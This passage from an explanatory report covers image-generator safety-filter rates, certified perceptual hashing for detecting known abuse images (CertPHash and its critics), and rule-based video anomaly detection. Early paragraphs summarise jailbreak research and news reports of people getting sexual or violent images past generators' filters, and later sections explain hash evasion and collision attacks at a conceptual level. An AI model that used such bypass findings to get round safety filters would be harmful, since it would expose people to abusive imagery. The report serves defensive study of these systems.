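| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |

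Most of the prompts led to a harmless picture. Of those that didn't, the system blocked 99.4% of the sexual prompts but only 78% of the prompts in the wrongdoing category.

Sunburst's overall rate of unsafe images shown was lower than the 1.64% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, either overall or in any category. The counts are small. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% was a change from four images to one. OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for Images 2.6.

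Outside testers have found larger gaps in image generators' safety filters. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports success rates of up to 74.47% on several current generators for attacks that use ordinary language and no automated search. In June 2026, The News International relayed a BBC report that a British security startup had obtained sexualised and graphically violent images from ChatGPT (*ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts*, 2026). In October, gen-ai.news reported that researchers could get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models fairly consistently (*OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes*, 2026).

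These findings are consistent with OpenAI's 1%. The 74.47% is the highest rate in a study designed to find weaknesses, whereas OpenAI's figure is an average over prompts chosen in advance. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance, 100 attempts would produce at least one unsafe image about 67% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a user could improve their chances by learning from each refusal, or lose the chance to continue if the provider closes their account.

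The plain-language results came from prompts that anyone could type, so they are less open to the complaint that jailbreak research tests things real people won't try. That complaint is partly fair to SneakyPrompt, which needed a program and access to a second model. Automated attacks are still an active subject, though, as Yang's 2026 paper with Jiang and Hu shows. Even rare failures matter when so many images are made. OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. OpenAI's test rate can't be applied to that total, because most users aren't trying to break the rules, but one failure in a million would still mean 3,000 images a week.

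## Certified image matching and rule-based video monitoring

Platforms that host users' photos need to spot copies of known illegal images, above all child sexual abuse material. This is a narrower task than that of an image generator's safety filter, which has to judge new images. Yang's main defensive paper on the narrower task, *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented the first perceptual hashing system with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change to an image up to a stated size can shift its hash beyond a set limit.

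### How platforms match known images

An ordinary file checksum changes completely if one pixel changes, so it can't recognise a resized or recompressed copy. Perceptual hashes change only a little after such edits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA (2009) reduces a picture to 144 numbers, Meta's PDQ (2019) to 256 bits and Apple's NeuralHash (2021) to 96 bits. More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024).

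The platform computes the hash of each upload and compares it with a database of hashes of known illegal images. Two images *x* and *x*′ match if

D(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ Δ,

where *f* is the hash function, D is the distance between two hashes and Δ is the match threshold. For PDQ, the distance is the number of bits that differ, and Yang and colleagues set Δ at 90. A match raises an alarm or sends the picture for further checks.

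In an evasion attack, someone alters an illegal image until its hash is more than Δ from the original's, so the platform misses it. In a collision attack, someone alters a harmless image until its hash matches that of an illegal one. This can get innocent content blocked or overwhelm the platform with false alarms. If the platform also keeps a list of approved images, an attacker can make an illegal image match one of those.

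Cao's group had already shown that both attacks work. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ because of proposals to build hash matching into encrypted messaging, where a match would decide whether a message stayed private. An attacker could stifle speech by making such a system flag legal but politically charged pictures. Prokos and colleagues concluded that existing hashes were probably too weak for this use.

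### The training objective

The tools for proving robustness work on neural networks, and PhotoDNA and PDQ aren't neural networks. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate them. Each training image *x* came with a label *y*, the hash that the existing system gives it. The training minimises

L = L_evasion + λL_collision + μL_func.

L_evasion is an upper bound on how far an attacker could push the hash of one image:

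max ‖*f*(T(*x*) + δ) − *y*‖₁, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the attacker's change, limited to size ε, and T is a random everyday edit, such as a rotation, a crop or JPEG compression. Ordinary adversarial training runs an attack to find a harmful δ and trains the network against it, so a stronger attack may still find a more harmful δ. The upper bound covers every δ within the size limit. Because the formula includes T, the network also learns to give edited copies nearly the same hash as the original.

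L_collision penalizes similar hashes for different images. It equals max(0, Δ − *d*), where *d* is a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different images when an attacker may alter both. With Δ = 90, a lower bound of 70 gives a penalty of 20, and a lower bound of 110 gives none. Without this term, the network could resist evasion by giving every image a similar hash. The team set the term's weight, λ, to 1. False matches were common at λ = 0, and the network missed more true copies, especially upside-down ones, at λ = 10.

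L_func keeps the bounds usable while the network learns. One part penalises bounds that grow too wide from layer to layer, and another keeps a balance between active and inactive neurons. Training starts with ε = 0 and gradually raises it to the target, while μ shrinks to zero, so the last stage uses only the other two terms. Even so, starting with μ = 0.5 instead of 0 raised the detection rate by 20% for cropped copies and 50% for mirrored ones.

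### Proving robustness to evasion and collision

To check for evasion, the verifier starts with the range of values an attacker could give the input and computes the range of possible outputs. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that has one input between −1 and 2 and three layers with weights 2, 3 and 4. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, sits between the layers.

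| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ReLU | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

Suppose the original input was 0.5, which gives an output of 12. An attacker could move the output by at most 36, to 48. A match threshold of 40 would make the input certifiably safe, but a threshold of 30 would not.

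The limits in this example are exact, but those for a real network are usually too wide. If two neurons always hold the same value, somewhere between 0 and 4, their difference is 0. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives the difference a range of −4 to 4. An image can therefore fail certification even though no attack on it would work. The team also used CROWN, a slower method that tracks linear inequalities and usually gives tighter bounds.

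To check for collisions, the verifier works backwards from each image's hash to calculate a region of input space that contains every image that could match it. If the regions for two images, A and B, don't overlap, no image can match both hashes. An attacker could still alter A until it leaves its own region and enters B's. But if A also has an evasion certificate, small changes can't take it out of its own region, so they can't make it match B's hash.

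This guarantee has a gap in practice because, to get tight enough bounds, Yang and colleagues considered only pictures whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most 96 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An altered version of a very different picture could fall outside that limit and still match.

### CertPHash's results

The table shows the percentage of images certified against evasion. The images were 64×64 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, and the networks imitated PhotoDNA.

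| Largest change | Ordinary training | Adversarial, trained at 8/255 | CertPHash, trained at 1/255 | CertPHash, trained at 2/255 | CertPHash, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 97.40 | 99.96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2/255 | 57.28 | 97.44 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 40.66 | 93.93 | 100 | 100 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 0.01 | 79.51 | 96.14 | 100 |

The contrast between 100% and 0.01% exaggerates the practical difference, because the 0.01% partly reflects loose bounds. CertPHash still had a large advantage when the team ran a real attack with changes of about 9/255, which evaded the adversarially trained network 68.8% of the time and CertPHash 1.0% of the time.

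The other main result, that 95% of images were certified against collision, comes from a different model, a four-layer network that imitated PDQ on MNIST's small handwritten digits. The collision verifier couldn't handle larger networks. The two networks without certified training scored 0%, again because their bounds were too loose. A real attack on the digit model produced collisions in 21.4% of attempts, with changes of about 13/255. This is compatible with the certificate, since the changes were larger than the 8/255 used in training and the attack started from a different digit. On the COCO photographs, collision attacks succeeded only slightly less often against CertPHash (18.7%) than against adversarial training (21.7%).

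A robust hash also has to recognise copies with ordinary edits. The team measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a true copy gets a closer match than an unrelated image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Over 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. This version of CertPHash was trained with an ε of 1/255 and had a certified rate of 79.51% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network recognised copies about as well, so certification doesn't explain the lead over the deployed systems.

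For a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues trained CertPHash on 50,000 explicit pictures and 50,000 photos of celebrities, then tested it on 12,000 other images. It averaged 0.91, compared with 0.80 for NeuralHash, but did worse on mirrored copies, at about 0.76. With a training ε of 8/255, all 6,000 explicit test images were certified against evasion at 8/255. The team tested collisions with an attack rather than a proof. No safe photo matched an explicit one at 8/255, but 21.3% did at 32/255. The test covered only altered copies of known pictures.

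Training on COCO took 5.9 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary training and 6.5 for adversarial training. After training, computing a hash takes no more computation than with an ordinary network of the same design. The team published its code and the models trained on ordinary photos, but limited the explicit-image models to researchers who ask for them. This was more cautious than the release of SneakyPrompt, whose code was public from the start.

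### The RD-PHash criticism

The strongest criticism of CertPHash is that its PDQ version leaves much of the hash unused. Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, measured this with per-bit entropy. If a bit equals 1 for a share *p* of images, its entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A bit's entropy ranges from 0, when the bit is the same for every image, to 1, when it is 1 for half of all images. The average entropy was 1.00 for PDQ's bits. For CertPHash's imitation, it was 0.50 with a training ε of 2/255 and 0.43 with 8/255.

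Bits that rarely change do little to tell images apart. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, two unrelated images differ in about 128 of 256 bits. With an average entropy of 0.50 per bit, they differ in at most 64 bits on average. That is below the threshold of 90 that Yang and colleagues used for PDQ, so a typical pair of unrelated images would count as a match. A platform could lower the threshold, but that would make evasion easier.

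PDQ breaks a picture into coarse patterns of light and dark and sets each bit according to whether one pattern's strength is above or below a cutoff. Many of these strengths are close to the cutoff, so small changes can flip their bits. RD-PHash mixes the values before applying the cutoff, which leaves fewer of them near it. This takes fewer than ten lines of code and no training. RD-PHash kept the entropy at 1.00 and reduced the number of bits that attacks flipped by up to 71%.

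RD-PHash is not certified, so a stronger attack might undo these gains. Jiang and colleagues measured entropy on only 1,000 COCO images and attacked 400 images. They didn't test collision attacks, and their method applies only to hashes built like PDQ.

Some of the same researchers later measured collisions directly in *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated 512×512-pixel photographs and counted two hashes as a match if at most 20% of their bits differed. Every pair collided under CertPHash's PDQ version, and 5.9% did under its PhotoDNA version. None of the six other hashes had a collision rate above 0.15%. A hash with even a 5.9% collision rate would be unusable on a large platform, though the result depends on the threshold.

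These tests may be unfair to the PDQ version. Yang's paper reports certified PDQ results only for handwritten digits, so the critics may have used photographs to test a model trained on digits. That would explain much of the failure, but it would also mean that nobody has shown certified PDQ-style hashing to work on photographs. The PhotoDNA version was trained on photographs, so its 5.9% figure is harder to dismiss.

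Sun and colleagues also proposed DualShield, an alternative that doesn't require retraining. It slightly alters an image before publication to make its hash more stable, then compares many randomly perturbed copies of the image and the upload and takes the majority result, a technique called randomised smoothing. Across eight hashes, DualShield cut the success rate of open-box evasion attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. It can only protect images it processes before publication, so it is better suited to copyright than to abuse material already in circulation. It also leaves the PDQ version's collision rate at 100%.

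### How weak are the deployed hashes?

The case for CertPHash depends partly on how easily attackers can beat the systems already in use, and researchers disagree about this. Madden and colleagues argued that earlier studies had exaggerated these systems' weakness by letting attackers make too many queries or distort the picture too much. When they allowed about 5,000 queries per image and limited the distortion, every attempt to match a chosen target failed against PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. The best evasion attack succeeded 1% of the time against PDQ and 28% against NeuralHash.

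The best evasion attack against PhotoDNA, though, succeeded 92% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that all three systems are notably robust. The test also used only 100 images. Attackers can do better with more queries. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks evaded PDQ 73% of the time using up to 8 million queries. The two sides mostly disagree about how much effort a real attacker would make. Someone with a copy of the hashing software can make millions of attempts without the platform noticing, so query counts that high seem realistic for systems that run on users' devices.

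More recent work suggests that collisions can happen between unaltered images. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed pictures of human faces and found several pairs of different-looking images with identical NeuralHash values after about 65,000 hashes. An ideal 96-bit hash would be expected to take about 280 trillion. They also found near-matches in PhotoDNA after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 hashes, and many cases where NeuralHash failed to match images it should have.

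With 65,000 images there are about 2 billion possible pairs, so an accidental collision between any two faces is still very unlikely. But a large service compares billions of uploads with a long list of hashes, so even a tiny error rate could lead to many false accusations. CertPHash's certificates don't address this problem directly, because they limit what an attacker can do to a particular image, and the collision certificates cover only the images tested. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) adds open-box attacks to the evidence against PhotoDNA.

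### Finding abnormal events in video

Hash matching needs a list of known images, but monitoring security video requires detecting events that nobody has listed in advance. *Follow the Rules* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to detect such events. Yang did most of the work as an intern at Honda Research Institute USA, which employed all her co-authors except Cao.

Most earlier systems learned from large amounts of normal footage and gave each new frame an anomaly score without explaining it. Asking a language model directly gives an explanation, but its answer may not match what counts as abnormal in a particular place. GPT-4V, for instance, classified skateboarding as normal even when the site allowed only walking.

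AnomalyRuler, the system in the paper, first derives rules from ten normal frames:

1. A vision-language model describes the people and objects in each frame.
2. GPT-4 turns each description into rules for what is normal, then infers by contrast what would be abnormal. If people are walking, then cycling and skateboarding become anomalies.
3. GPT-4 combines the ten sets of rules, keeping the common elements of the normal ones to reduce the effect of mistaken descriptions.

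To check a new video, the system describes each frame and looks for words linked to anomalies, such as "riding". It then smooths the results over time, so one misread frame doesn't trigger an alarm. Finally, a smaller language model, Mistral, checks each result against the rules and explains its decision.

The third step borrows its reasoning from randomised smoothing, since an error in one frame is unlikely to recur in most of the others. Unlike CertPHash, however, AnomalyRuler comes with no proof. The team tested it on three sets of real footage and one of computer-generated scenes (UBnormal). These are the ROC-AUC scores as percentages:

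| Dataset | AnomalyRuler | Best rival using images alone | Best rival overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| CUHK Avenue | 89.7 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| ShanghaiTech | 85.2 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| UBnormal | 71.9 | 62.7 | 71.8 |

Yang and colleagues describe this performance as state of the art, which is true mainly on the two harder datasets when compared with methods that use only images. Methods that use extra information, such as body poses or object detector output, did better on three of the four datasets. AnomalyRuler's main advantage is that it needs only ten normal frames and no training. Its rules also transferred well between datasets. A simpler version using rules from ShanghaiTech scored 97.4 on Ped2, compared with 95.7 for the best competing method.

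On ShanghaiTech, AnomalyRuler caught 64.3% of abnormal frames, and 90.2% of the frames it flagged were abnormal. Mistral caught only 6.2% when asked directly, without rules. In a separate test on 100 frames, AnomalyRuler gave the right answer for the right reason 83% of the time. That figure rose to 99% when the researchers corrected the frame descriptions by hand, so most of the errors came from misreading the picture. The choice of vision model therefore matters. BLIP-2, one alternative, reported a skateboarder in a frame that showed only people walking.

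The rules can be questionable too. The published list for ShanghaiTech treats running, loitering near a rubbish bin and unfamiliar yellow objects as abnormal. Ten frames can't show everything that people normally do in a place, so the system may flag harmless behaviour because it didn't appear in them. An operator can at least read the plain-language rules and remove the bad ones, which is much harder with a conventional anomaly detector. But a system that is easy to adapt would also help someone who wanted to monitor people illegally. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but suggest only adding unspecified security mechanisms.
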